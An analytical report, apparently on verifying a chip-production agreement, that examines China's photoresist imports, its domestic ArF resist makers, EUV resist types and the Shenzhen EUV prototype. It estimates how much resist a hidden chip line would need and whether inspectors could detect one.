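| A hidden line of 10,000 wafers a month starts buying | +0.6 tonnes | 0.03% |
| All ArF immersion resist stops, low estimate | −13.5 tonnes | 0.8% |
| All ArF immersion resist stops, high estimate | −54 tonnes | 3% |
| Actual change from February to March 2026 | +463 tonnes | 26% |

Even if Japan had stopped all deliveries of ArF immersion resist to China's advanced fabs, the total could therefore have stayed flat or risen, because the loss would have been within the trade's ordinary fluctuations. Shi acknowledges that the customs figures do not list ArF and EUV resist separately, but still treats the steady total as evidence against the rumour. It is good evidence only against a halt that included the cheaper grades.

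The claim about 111.3 tonnes is an exception because the fall it describes is large enough to check. A 95% fall would mean that China's imports of semiconductor-grade resist dropped by about 2,100 tonnes, from about 2,230 tonnes in the first quarter of 2025. Total imports in the first quarter of 2026 were 5,075 tonnes, which would have been 29% lower than a year before if nothing else had changed. The column reports a slight rise for January to May, though its tonnage is doubtful. The claim also can't have come straight from the public total, because the code has no category for semiconductor-grade resist.

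A hidden production line would be far harder to detect in import data than an embargo. The largest line considered earlier would need about 7 tonnes of immersion resist a year, or 0.033% of imports at Shi's rate. If the column's 21,100 tonnes arrived in five months, imports would total about 50,000 tonnes a year and the line's share would be 0.014%. The difference between these shares would not matter in practice to an inspector.

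The value of the imports would be more informative than their weight, because advanced resist is expensive. If a grade makes up a share w of the weight and costs p times as much per kilogram as everything else, its share of the value is

s = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − w)

Suppose ArF immersion resist costs 20 times as much as the other resist under the code, a ratio chosen only for illustration. On the low estimate, it would account for about 13% of the value but only 0.8% of the weight. If it stopped arriving, the average price per kilogram would drop by about 12%, and an analyst who followed prices each month would have a fair chance of noticing. But the hidden line's purchases would be only 0.65% of the value, and exchange rate changes or an ordinary price rise could easily mask them.

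### Data that would have settled the matter

If customs records had listed each shipment's grade, monthly totals for ArF immersion resist through the autumn of 2026 would have shown whether deliveries stopped once the old orders had been filled. China or Japan could create customs codes for each grade, but officers would have to rely on the exporter's description because they cannot tell an ArF resist from a KrF resist by looking at the bottle.

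Knowing the seller would help distinguish a government restriction from a company's own problems. If the Japanese government had told suppliers to stop, TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm should all have reduced their ArF deliveries at about the same time. If Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity, only its KrF deliveries would have fallen. Sales records would also cover resist that these companies make outside Japan, which does not count as an import from Japan.

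The names of the companies receiving the shipments would show who was affected. A shortage might hit small fabs first, because a supplier would want to protect its largest customers. A political measure would be more likely to target SMIC and other makers of advanced chips. Chinese customs already collects the importer's name, but the public totals leave it out.

Order dates would have been the most direct test of the claim that suppliers were refusing new business. Only the suppliers and their customers have those dates, and either could have settled the dispute by publishing a few months of them.

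## How far Chinese makers of ArF immersion photoresist have come

Photoresist that a Chinese company makes and sells inside China does not appear in import statistics or Japanese order books, so a hidden fab that could rely on such a company would leave much less evidence abroad. Several Chinese companies now sell ArF resist, including the immersion type that a 7-nanometre line without EUV machines needs. Their share of the Chinese market is reportedly below 1%, but that might still be enough for a hidden line, which would need very little resist.

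### From a first sample to regular deliveries

A company that announces a new photoresist may still be years from selling much of it. Its samples and pilot batches must first pass qualification, and the first order after that is often small. The company's plant capacity shows only how much it could make if customers wanted it.

Dinglong, a maker of chip materials in Wuhan, has published enough figures to trace its resists through these stages. Some come from its December 2024 reply to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, which had questioned its plan to issue bonds for a photoresist plant. Dinglong had reason to sound capable because it wanted the money, but it was answering a regulator's sceptical questions. By October 2024 it had developed 20 KrF and ArF resists. Five had completed pilot production, customers were testing samples of another five, and the other ten had not left the company. By mid-2026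 it had more than 40 such resists, of which nearly 30 had reached customer testing and eight had batch orders.

### The main companies

| Company | Yearly capacity | Furthest stage reported for ArF resist | Finest node claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nata Opto-electronic | 50 tonnes of ArF | Six resists qualified, small sales | – |
| Dinglong | 330 tonnes of KrF and ArF | Four resists with batch orders | 7 nm, as a development goal |
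| Xuzhou B&C | – | Qualified, sales starting to grow | 14 nm |
| Red Avenue (Beijing Kempur) | – | Said to be capable of mass production | – |
| Hengkun | About 500 tonnes of KrF and ArF planned | – | Below 14 nm, class of resist not given |

#### Nata Opto-electronic

Nata's main business is speciality gases and other chemicals for chipmaking. One of its ArF resists passed a customer's qualification in 2020, and the company has since expanded its ArF capacity from 25 to 50 tonnes a year.

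Sales have grown much more slowly. *前驱体与电子特气基本盘稳健，ArF光刻胶产业化进程加快* (赵, 2026) reports that Nata had three qualified ArF resists on sale in 2024 and earned just over 10 million yuan from them. It qualified three more in 2025, and its photoresist revenue passed 20 million yuan, less than 1% of the company's total. 赵, a stockbroker's analyst, recommends buying the shares but describes the business as only beginning to move from qualification towards steady supply. He doesn't say how many of the six are immersion resists, or which nodes and layers customers use them for.

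Nata's own claim is also modest. In February 2026 it said it could reliably supply early orders, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The United States added Nata and its subsidiaries to its Entity List in December 2024, restricting their purchases of American goods and technology.

#### Dinglong

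Dinglong started later but has moved faster. It began work on KrF and ArF resist in 2022 and won its first order for each in late 2024. Together the two orders were worth just over a million yuan.

Dinglong's first production line can make 30 tonnes a year and was meant for test batches and small orders. A second, with a capacity of 300 tonnes a year, started up in March 2026. This second line can make more than 30 types of resist, according to *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China's First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant* (Tang, 2026). Customers were receiving regular batches of several types but were still testing more than half of the types.

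The best evidence of use in production comes from Dinglong's *Announcement on Voluntary Disclosure of Progress on Significant Orders* (2026). After the new line opened, the company delivered hundreds of gallons of KrF and ArF immersion resist to two leading chipmakers, which used it in mass production and then ordered nearly 1,000 gallons more. Eight resists (four ArF and four KrF) had batch orders, five more than at the end of March. The announcement doesn't give separate volumes for KrF and ArF or name the customers or the layers they print with the resist.

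These quantities are still small for the plant, since an order of 1,000 gallons would take up little more than 1% of its yearly capacity. Dinglong publishes utilisation rates for its polishing pads and several other products, but not for photoresist. The product group that includes photoresist brought in 65 million yuan in the first four months of 2026, down from 71 million a year earlier, so resist sales had not yet added much to the group's revenue.

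Dinglong's statements show how loosely people use the term "mass production". The company announced on 19 March that its new plant had begun mass production. About a week later, it told investors in its *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026) that China had not yet achieved large-scale mass production of KrF, ArF or EUV resist. Both statements can be true if the first means that the plant was running and the second refers to the amount sold.

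The annual report also says that KrF and ArF resists cover nodes from 250 to 7 nanometres, but this range describes the two classes in general, not Dinglong's own products. The company says it is still pursuing breakthroughs in ArF immersion resist for 28 to 7 nanometres, and it expects steadier growth from older nodes.

#### Xuzhou B&C

Xuzhou B&C has the strongest background in photoresist ingredients. Its ArF immersion resists are mainly for 45 to 28 nanometre chips. It reportedly made a breakthrough in developing immersion resist for 14 nanometre chips in 2024, but that doesn't mean a fab uses the product.

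The company's chairman, Fu Zhiwei, said in March 2026 that its better KrF and ArF resists had passed tests at leading chipmakers and that sales were beginning to grow. He also said the company aimed to mass-produce several core materials for advanced nodes over the next five years, which suggests that the products already on sale are for less demanding work. These claims are promotional, and they are also secondhand, since TrendForce took them from the South China Morning Post and the Chinese outlet Finance WUJI.

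Hubble Investment, a fund linked to Huawei, put 300 million yuan into Xuzhou B&C in 2021. Huawei is also a major customer for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, so it has a direct interest in a domestic resist for AI chips and may be able to persuade SMIC to test one.

#### Red Avenue and Beijing Kempur

Red Avenue New Materials, which also makes chemicals for the rubber industry, controls the resist maker Beijing Kempur. TrendForce, citing Finance WUJI, reports that Red Avenue has more than 40% of the domestic market for KrF resist. Tang puts the combined share of all Chinese makers at 3 to 5%, so the 40% can't be a share of all the KrF resist that Chinese fabs buy. If it covers only sales by Chinese companies, Red Avenue has between 1 and 2% of the whole Chinese market.

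The same article describes it as one of the very few Chinese companies able to mass-produce ArF resist. That claim comes without a sales volume, customer or process node, so it is weaker evidence than Dinglong's repeat orders.

#### Other companies

Hengkun has raised 1.01 billion yuan on the stock market, partly to add about 500 tonnes of KrF and ArF capacity, according to TrendForce. A fund backed by the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory invested 40 million yuan. Hengkun is said to offer photoresist products for logic chips below 14 nanometres, but the class of resist isn't specified, so the claim doesn't show that fabs use its ArF resist at those nodes.

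Shanghai Sinyang has also built KrF and ArF capacity. Suzhou Ruihong sells i-line resist to SMIC and other large Chinese fabs and makes several KrF resists in volume. Neither is known to supply ArF immersion resist for 7-nanometre production.

### Ingredients made in China

A resist maker with a good formula still needs the resins, photoacid generators and other ingredients. Dinglong said in its reply to the exchange that companies can buy most ingredients for simpler resists on the open market. Foreign producers make the ingredients for harder resists to order, and Chinese companies can't obtain them commercially. Most Chinese resist makers depend on ingredients they can buy, so they either can't make the harder resists or can't match the performance of imported ones.

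The chemistry of ArF resist is slow to copy. Some monomers take more than five reactions to make, and some photoacid generators take ten. At a 90% yield per reaction, ten reactions would leave about 35% of the material, and each could add impurities. Dinglong says metal contamination in monomers for ArF resist may have to stay below one part per billion. TOK reports less than one part per trillion in its most advanced products, although the figures are not strictly comparable because Dinglong's is for an ingredient and TOK's is for finished resist.

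Resin is also difficult to make because its molecules are long chains, and if their lengths vary too much, parts of the film dissolve at different speeds and leave a rough edge. Chemists measure this variation with an index that equals 1 when all the chains have the same length. Dinglong says its methods keep the index below 1.2 for KrF resin and below 1.4 for ArF resin.

Three of the Chinese companies make many of these ingredients themselves. Dinglong produces resins, monomers, photoacid generators and quenchers, but it warned investors that it had mastered the key ingredients for only some resists, and that almost every new product needs its own. Nata's subsidiary in Ningbo can make monomers, resins and light-sensitive compounds, according to 赵. Xuzhou B&C has developed a similar range since 2006. It reportedly began supplying JSR in 2012 as the Japanese company's only foreign supplier,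 so at least some of its ingredients met the standards of a leading resist maker.

Chinese resist makers still depend on foreign suppliers elsewhere in the process. Dinglong ordered several key machines for its new resist plant from abroad. It also budgeted 170 million yuan, more than a fifth of the project's cost, for two machines to test its products. Such tests require access to a scanner, and most of China's advanced scanners are imported. According to the research firm Trend Bank, 49% of the world's makers of resist ingredients are Japanese. That figure counts companies, so it is a poor guide to how much of each ingredient Japan supplies.

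This weakens one way to detect domestic resist. A Chinese company that mixed purchased ingredients might leave a trail of orders in Japan. But if Chinese companies cannot buy the ingredients for the most difficult resists abroad, a company that makes one must have produced the ingredients itself or found a Chinese source. Japanese orders would therefore be least likely to reveal production of the resist that is critical to a 7-nanometre line.

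### Two readings of a share below 1%

Chinese companies supplied about 1% of the KrF and ArF resist used in China in 2022, according to an industry estimate that Dinglong gave the stock exchange. In March 2026 Tang put their share at 3 to 5% for KrF and less than 1% for ArF, while TrendForce reported less than 1% for both. Their share of the older g-line and i-line resists was over 20%. The two ArF figures agree, but they may come from the same original estimate, and neither article explains how the share was measured.

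Nata's sales provide a rough check on the published share. China's market for wafer photoresist was worth about 7 billion yuan in 2025. Worldwide spending on ArF resist that year was forecast at US$1.07 billion, or about 35% of all spending on semiconductor photoresist. If the proportion was the same in China, Chinese fabs spent about 2.4 billion yuan on ArF resist, and Nata's sales of 20 million yuan were 0.8% of that. The published share was therefore about right for 2025, although Dinglong's orders may have pushed the actual share above 1% in 2026.

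This small share could mean that China will depend on Japan for a long time. Nata's sales were still tiny five years after its first qualification, and Xuzhou B&C's chairman gave himself another five years for advanced products. Dinglong says that fabs won't change their process settings to suit a domestic resist, because one change can affect later steps and reduce yield. A new supplier must therefore match the imported product's behaviour almost exactly, which can mean trying hundreds or thousands of ingredient combinations. Even if Nata's sales doubled every year and the market stopped growing, the company would need about six years to supply half of China's ArF resist.

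Alternatively, the share may be about to rise quickly. Dinglong won its state-backed projects for three kinds of photoresist through competitive bidding, and Hengkun and Xuzhou B&C have investors connected to chipmakers that need a secure supply. Together, Dinglong, Nata and Hengkun have built or planned 880 tonnes of KrF and ArF capacity, nearly half of the 1,817 tonnes of semiconductor photoresist of all classes that Trend Bank estimates China needed in 2023.

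Customers have also become more willing to help. Dinglong says chipmakers on the US Entity List asked it to enter the business because they feared losing foreign supply. It developed its fastest product in one month, and a customer approved a sample of another product after a month of tests. These were early tests rather than full qualification, which may also be getting faster. TMTPost reported in September 2026 that the time needed to qualify domestic resist had fallen from one or two years to between six and twelve months.

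The sales figures support the first reading for now. Plant capacity is a poor guide to the near future because existing plants are mostly idle, and more capacity doesn't help Chinese companies match each imported resist. But the rapid rise in the number of Dinglong products with orders is hard to dismiss. Japanese suppliers will probably still provide most of China's ArF immersion resist for several years, while Chinese companies will likely supply a growing share of the resist for less demanding layers.

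### What a small share amounts to in litres

A hidden line needs only enough resist for itself, not for all the fabs of a commercial industry. By the earlier estimate, a line of 10,000 wafers a month would use about 7,200 litres of immersion resist a year, and a line a tenth that size would use about 720 litres.

Nata doesn't publish its sales volume, but Dinglong's prices allow an estimate. Dinglong's KrF and ArF resists typically sell for 7,000 to 45,000 yuan a gallon, or about 1,850 to 11,900 yuan a litre. Nata's 2025 revenue of 20 million yuan would correspond to about 1,700 litres at the highest of these prices and about 10,800 litres at the lowest. The true figure is probably closer to 1,700, because ArF resist generally costs more than KrF resist. Nata's plant was therefore running at between 3 and 22% of its capacity.

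The table below compares these quantities with what a hidden line would use, assuming that a litre of resist weighs about a kilogram and that half of Dinglong's follow-up order was for ArF immersion resist.

| Quantity | Litres |
|---|---|
| Yearly need of a hidden line, 1,000 wafers a month | 720 |
| 1% of the immersion resist that Chinese fabs use in a year, low estimate | 1,620 |
| Nata's 2025 sales, at the highest price | 1,700 |
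| Half of Dinglong's follow-up order | 1,900 |
| 1% of the immersion resist that Chinese fabs use in a year, high estimate | 6,480 |
| Yearly need of a hidden line, 10,000 wafers a month | 7,200 |
| Yearly capacity of Dinglong's first line | 30,000 |
| Yearly capacity of Nata's plant | 50,000 |
| Yearly capacity of Dinglong's new plant | 300,000 |

Even on the cautious estimate, Nata sold more than twice as much resist in 2025 as the smaller line would need. At a yield of 30%, 1,700 litres would be enough for about half a million dies. Nata's 2024 sales, about 840 litres, would also have been enough for the smaller line. The larger line would need several times Nata's estimated output, but only 14% of Nata's capacity, or 2.4% of the capacity of Dinglong's new plant. Dinglong's first resist line alone could make four times as much as the larger chip line needs.

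Chinese makers could therefore have a market share below 1% and still supply enough resist for a serious violation. Market share would be a useful measure only if the agreement also had to prevent China from replacing Japanese resist in its whole chip industry.

These comparisons cover only quantity. They assume that Nata's and Dinglong's products could print the fine layers of a 7-nanometre chip, but no Chinese company has reported a production order for that purpose. A production line for such chips also needs several different immersion resists, so the total volume could be sufficient even if an essential resist were missing.

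### The quality limits at 7 nanometres

Resolution is probably not the main obstacle. Dinglong has made small quantities of an ArF immersion resist that prints features of 37.5 nanometres, about the limit of an immersion scanner in a single exposure. A Chinese industry association confirmed that the resist had passed its first test at a major fab. Self-aligned quadruple patterning needs less resolution, because the first exposure can print lines that repeat every 160 nanometres.

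The resist also has to leave smooth edges and few defects, and behave the same way in every batch. In its reply, Dinglong names all three as difficulties but gives no defect counts, roughness measurements or comparison between production batches. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far its resist still falls short of the Japanese products.

#### Defects

Defects matter especially for AI processors because their dies are large. The earlier yield estimate assumed 0.14 defects per square centimetre and a die of 8 square centimetres. By the same formula, a domestic resist that doubled the number of defects would cut the yield from about 30% to 10%. The yield of a small phone chip of 1 square centimetre would fall only from 87% to 76%, before any losses from slow chips.

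| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of AI dies | Wafers for 100,000 working dies | Immersion resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 30% | 5,600 | 330 litres |
| 0.28 | 10% | 16,700 | 1,000 litres |
| 0.42 | 3% | 55,600 | 3,300 litres |

A commercial fab could not afford to lose two-thirds of its output to save on resist. A government that wanted 100,000 dies a year might accept a yield of 10%, because the line would start only about 1,400 wafers a month and the extra resist would still be easy to obtain. At a yield of 3%, the line would have to start about 4,600 wafers a month, and scanners and other machines would limit production much more than photoresist would.

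The effect on yield also limits what can be inferred from Dinglong's orders. Its target customers include memory chip makers, whose chips have spare cells to replace faulty ones. A resist that works well enough for memory or small logic chips could still ruin too many large AI dies.

#### Line roughness

Rough edges matter more with multiple patterning. In the self-aligned method, a wobble in the edge of a coarse line can shift the narrow lines beside it. A wobble of 3 nanometres is less than 4% of an 80-nanometre line but 15% of a 20-nanometre gap. The later exposures that cut the lines into separate wires must also be accurate, because a badly shaped opening can leave two wires connected or cut one in the wrong place.

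The fab can correct some of this by adjusting the exposure, the bakes or the etching. Existing fabs avoid such changes because their processes already work with imported resist. A new hidden line could more freely design its process around a domestic product, although it would then lose some of the advantage of copying a declared line.

#### Batch consistency

A large fab needs fresh resist throughout the year and can't stop to adjust its process each time a delivery behaves differently. Even a single bad batch can be costly, as TSMC's losses in 2019 showed.

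A small project could largely avoid this problem. A supplier might be able to make the 330 litres needed for 100,000 dies in one or two batches of each formula. The fab could test several batches, use the best and finish production before the resist expired. A production line that ran for years would eventually need consistent deliveries, but it could reject many more batches than a commercial customer would tolerate.

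### Using domestic resist to free imported resist

Chinese resist could help a hidden 7-nanometre line even if it never became good enough to print the line's finest layers. A declared fab could use domestic resist for its easier immersion layers, keep ordering the same amount from Japan and send the unused Japanese resist to the hidden line. Japanese suppliers would see no increase in orders, and the declared fab's imports would still match its production.

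For example, the 1,900 litres of ArF immersion resist assumed to be in Dinglong's follow-up order could free up the same amount of imported resist, enough to supply more than two hidden lines, each processing 1,000 wafers a month, for a year. The freed resist would be formulated for the easier layers, so a hidden line would still need other resist for the hardest ones. But it would need much less, and a declared 7-nanometre fab could more easily explain a small increase in its purchases.

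The tests needed for this substitution would not look suspicious, because Chinese fabs already have good commercial reasons to qualify domestic resist. An inspector who compared a fab's production only with its resist imports would miss the substitution, and would also need to know how much resist the fab had bought from Chinese companies.

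## EUV photoresist and China's prototype EUV machine

Chinese fabs buy ArF immersion resist for many legal products, so even an unusually large order could have an innocent explanation. But ASML, the only company that sells EUV scanners, has never shipped one to China, so a Chinese buyer that ordered EUV resist every month would have no known production line to use it on. An inspector could learn more or less from such orders depending on who sells the resist, how close China is to a working machine, and whether anyone else in China might want the material.

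### What EUV asks of a resist

EUV resists have to form a pattern from very few photons. For the same absorbed energy, EUV light sets off only a fourteenth as many reactions in the film as ArF light, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). Lee (2021) explains in *Quantum electrodynamical formulation of photochemical acid generation* that shot noise, the random variation in where photons land, averages out when photons are plentiful but becomes severe in EUV exposure.

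If a spot absorbs N photons on average, the typical variation from spot to spot is

relative variation = 1 ÷ √N

If a scanner delivers 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre and the film absorbs a fifth of it, a square 5 nanometres on a side absorbs about 100 EUV photons, give or take 10%. With ArF light, it would absorb about 1,400, give or take less than 3%.

This noise is one cause of rough edges and of the rare, random gaps in large arrays that *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) describes. The resist's molecules are also unevenly spread, which adds to the noise. The electrons that each photon knocks loose also carry the reaction sideways. According to *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026), this causes blur, which along with rough edges limits how small transistors can get.

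A fab can reduce the noise with more light, but halving it takes four times the dose and roughly four times the exposure time. A more sensitive resist keeps the scanner fast at the cost of more noise. Letting the acid travel further smooths the edges but blurs the pattern. Chemists often sum up this trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity in one number:

Z = R³ × LER² × dose

R is the half-pitch, and LER (line-edge roughness) measures how far an edge strays from a straight line. A better resist has a lower Z. With the same Z and roughness, reducing the half-pitch from 16 nanometres to 13 takes almost twice the dose. This is only a rule of thumb. Researchers found the trade-off in older resists, and *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics* cautions that it may work differently under EUV light.

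### Three types of EUV resist

TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu make most of the chemically amplified resists for EUV, the same general type that ArF and KrF scanners use. The polymers in these resists absorb relatively little EUV light, and the acid that forms during exposure spreads through the resist, adding blur to the pattern.

Metal-oxide resists contain tin, which helps them absorb EUV light much better than chemically amplified resists. JSR's American subsidiary Inpria developed the best-known ones. Inpria says its resists absorb EUV about five times as efficiently and have building blocks about a fifth of the size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. Those figures come from the seller, but *Patterning Sn-based EUV resists with low-energy electrons* (2019) also gives better absorption as the main advantage of adding metals.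 Fabs still spin these resists onto the wafer as a liquid, and can use an upgraded version of the same track.

Lam Research, an American chip equipment maker, sells a third type of resist that starts as a vapour. Its machine deposits the resist on the wafer as a thin solid film, which is also developed without liquid. This dry development keeps surface tension from pulling over the narrowest lines, which can happen in wet development as the liquid drains away. The research centre imec has qualified dry resist for printing wires that repeat every 28 nanometres, according to TechPowerUp's *Lam Research Establishes 28nm Pitch in High-Resolution Patterning Through Dry Photoresist Technology*.

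| Type | How the fab applies it | Main suppliers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemically amplified | Spins on a liquid | TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu | Volume production of processors and memory |
| Metal-oxide | Spins on a liquid | JSR, through Inpria | First large plant due to start mass production |
| Dry | Deposits a film from vapour | Lam Research (machines), Entegris and Gelest (chemicals) | Chosen for production by one memory maker, volume unpublished |

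Only chemically amplified resists are clearly in large-scale use. JSR (2024) announced a photoresist plant in South Korea, and in mid-2026 Tom's Hardware still expected the plant to start mass-producing metal-oxide resist that year for Samsung and SK Hynix memory chips. Dry resist may have reached large-scale use sooner. In January 2025, Lam announced that an unnamed leading memory maker had picked it as the standard production tool for its most advanced chips (Semiconductor Digest).

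Dry resist would be a serious gap in a monitoring scheme built around the Japanese suppliers. Its chemicals come from Entegris and Gelest, which have agreed with Lam to provide what Entegris calls a "dual-source supply". Dry resist also uses very little material, because no liquid spins off the edge of the wafer. A film 30 nanometres thick on one wafer contains about 0.002 millilitres. A line that coated 20,000 wafers a month would put 42 millilitres into its films, and would need less than half a litre even if it wasted nine-tenths of the vapour.

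The machines would be a better clue, since a hidden line could not use dry resist without Lam's equipment or a copy of it. Liquid resists also need special machines, called tracks. *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* (Patel, 2021) reported that the Japanese company Tokyo Electron supplied every track then in use for EUV.

The list of suppliers could also grow. JSR (2025) announced that it and Lam had ended a long patent dispute by agreeing to license each other's technology, including dry resist. JSR signed a similar agreement with Entegris in May 2026, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Entegris, Inc. and JSR Corporation Sign EUV Materials Cross-Licensing Deal* (2026).

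### The Shenzhen prototype

China has no production line for any of these resists but is trying to build one. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine generated EUV light but had not made working chips. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers in companies and state institutes, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*.

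The builders relied on ASML's technology. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* describes former ASML employees working under false names and about 100 graduates taking apart and reassembling ASML parts. The mirrors are the hardest parts to copy. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier for some of them, and Chinese firms reportedly can't yet make surfaces as smooth as Zeiss's.

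China's government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. Even 2030 would be fast, since ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and chipmakers first used its machines commercially in 2018 and 2019. China has the advantage of copying a design known to work.

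#### What has changed in 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML denied it and pointed out that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing (Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The US government has published no evidence for this claim.

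China could not quickly copy an EUV machine even if it obtained a smuggled one. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that engineers could learn a lot about individual parts, but not how to make thousands of them work together or how to maintain the assembled machine.

The Shenzhen machine had made no chips by August, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography but gave no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

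That month a startup called Langdao Silex also showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and, it said, 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production and names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the light source is only one component of a scanner.

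Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said a Chinese ArF machine had attracted attention some years ago, but he had never heard of it being used in mass production. That precedent is less discouraging now, because Chinese fabs were testing five domestic immersion scanners by the end of July.

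A secret fab could also use a much slower machine than a commercial one. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, exposing a whole wafer takes about 21 joules. If the full 15 watts entered the scanner and the mirrors delivered 1% of it to the wafer, each exposure would take about 140 seconds, and one machine running continuously could make roughly 18,000 exposures a month. That is too slow for a commercial fab but nearly enough for a line making 1,000 wafers a month. The mirrors and the machine's overall reliability may therefore delay a secret line for longer than the light source's power does.

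### How much resist a small EUV line would use

The formula for immersion resist also works for liquid EUV resist, with the same volumes per coat. Patel expected TSMC's 3-nanometre process to need more than 20 EUV exposures per wafer. China's first EUV process would probably be less advanced and use EUV for fewer layers, so the low case below assumes ten exposures.

| For 1,000 wafer starts a month | Low case | Central case | High case |
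|---|---|---|---|
| EUV coats per wafer | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Volume per coat | 0.5 mL | 1.5 mL | 3 mL |
| Rework and testing | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Resist per month | 5 litres | 30 litres | 94 litres |
| One-gallon bottles per month | 1–2 | 8 | 25 |
| Resist per year | 60 litres | 360 litres | 1,125 litres |

In the central case, the line's EUV resist use would be half the immersion resist use of an immersion-only line of the same size. It would still need immersion resist for other layers. At a yield of 30%, it would make 216,000 AI dies a year, although a new process on an unproven machine would probably have a much lower yield.

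Starting the line could take as much resist as running it for a month. Connecting each resist to a track uses 8 to 10 litres, so a line with three EUV resists would flush away 24 to 30 litres before it printed anything.

Eight bottles a month is a small order even for a specialised chemical, so an inspector looking for a large delivery would miss this line. The order would be suspicious only because the buyer was in China.

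### Innocent explanations for a delivery

Suppose inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding the resist orders of a hidden EUV line, and a 1% chance of seeing a similar pattern of orders if there were no such line. Finding that pattern would then multiply the odds of a hidden EUV line by 60, whereas the unexplained order in the earlier example only tripled the odds. Both percentages are invented. The 1% matters most, and it depends on how often someone in China might buy EUV resist for another reason.

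#### Research

Laboratories are the most likely honest buyers. A laboratory that coated 20 wafers a day with 1.5 millilitres per coat would use less than a litre a month. EUV resists also respond to electrons, so a university or a mask maker might want some for drawing patterns with an electron beam. That would take little resist too, because a single mask can print thousands of wafers.

The Shenzhen project is harder to tell apart from production. If its engineers coated 200 wafers a day to test their machine, they would use 9 litres of resist a month, more than the small line in the low case, and they would also have to flush their tracks. An inspector could not tell from the volume alone whether the resist was for testing or for making chips to sell. Either would be important, because a laboratory that needs so much resist has a machine that works fairly well.

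#### Foreign-owned fabs

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all own fabs in China and use EUV at home, but their Chinese fabs don't have EUV machines because the export ban covers every fab in China, whoever owns it. A company could send partly finished wafers abroad for their EUV layers, but it would also apply the photoresist there, since the machine that coats the wafers stands beside the scanner.

Centralized purchasing could still confuse an inspector about which plant uses EUV resist. South Korean chipmakers apparently bought hydrogen fluoride centrally and sent some of it to their Chinese plants. EUV resist could be forwarded in the same way unnoticed if the supplier recorded only the head office as the customer. The supplier's records would have to show which plant received each bottle.

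#### Resale through other countries

The Shenzhen project salvaged parts from older machines and bought more on secondary markets, using middlemen to make the purchases hard to trace, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. Some of the equipment originally came from Nikon and Canon (Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*).

Resist would be harder to get this way than used parts, which can be stored for years, because a fab needs regular supplies of fresh, refrigerated resist. There are also few genuine customers. Heise names TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron as the large users of EUV, so a supplier would have good reason to question a trading company that wanted several bottles a month.

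Diversion from one of those large users would be much harder to spot. A fab that started 100,000 wafers each month and coated each one 20 times would use about 3,000 litres of EUV resist each month. Corrupt employees could take 30 litres, or 1%, and record it as rework, but they would have to keep doing so in a country that had probably signed the agreement. The Chinese government could order one of its declared fabs to hand over immersion resist, but none of those fabs has any EUV resist to spare.

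A shipper could also mislabel the bottles as KrF resist, and customs officers would probably not notice. The manufacturer would know what it had sold, so mislabeling would work only with its help or after the first sale.

Resist records could have helped test Lutnick's accusation. ASML could not prove that none of its machines was in China, but the resist suppliers could have checked whether anyone there was buying enough resist to run one. Finding no such orders would have made a working production line less likely, but it would have done almost nothing to rule out a machine that engineers had taken apart to study.

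### Chinese EUV resist

China might avoid foreign suppliers by making its own EUV resist. No Chinese company is known to supply EUV resist to a fab, but a line using 360 litres a year doesn't need a large supplier, since a pilot plant could make that much in a few batches.

Much of the research on EUV resists is public, so Chinese chemists can build on it. The scientific literature describes tin-based resists, polymers with a controlled sequence of building blocks and many other candidates. Chinese researchers also contribute to it. In 2025, for example, chemists at Tsinghua University published a resist based on tellurium, which, like tin, absorbs EUV strongly.

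Researchers can also test a new resist without a scanner. A synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright light, can supply EUV at the right wavelength. Researchers split the light into beams that overlap on the resist, which creates a pattern of fine stripes without a mask or Zeiss's mirrors. Shanghai has a synchrotron equipped for this. Some of the chemistry can be studied without EUV light, because electrons with energies below about 80 electronvolts cause much of the reaction. *Patterning Sn-based EUV resists* describes experiments that exposed tin compounds to such electrons directly.

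These tests can show that a resist prints fine lines at a reasonable dose, but not that it does so reliably. A test area a tenth of a millimetre on a side, with a hole every 40 nanometres, contains about 6 million holes. A die of 8 square centimetres with the same pattern would contain 500 billion. A resist that failed to print one hole in a billion would nearly always look perfect in the test, but would leave about 500 missing on the die. To find such faults, developers need to expose and inspect whole wafers, which takes a working scanner.

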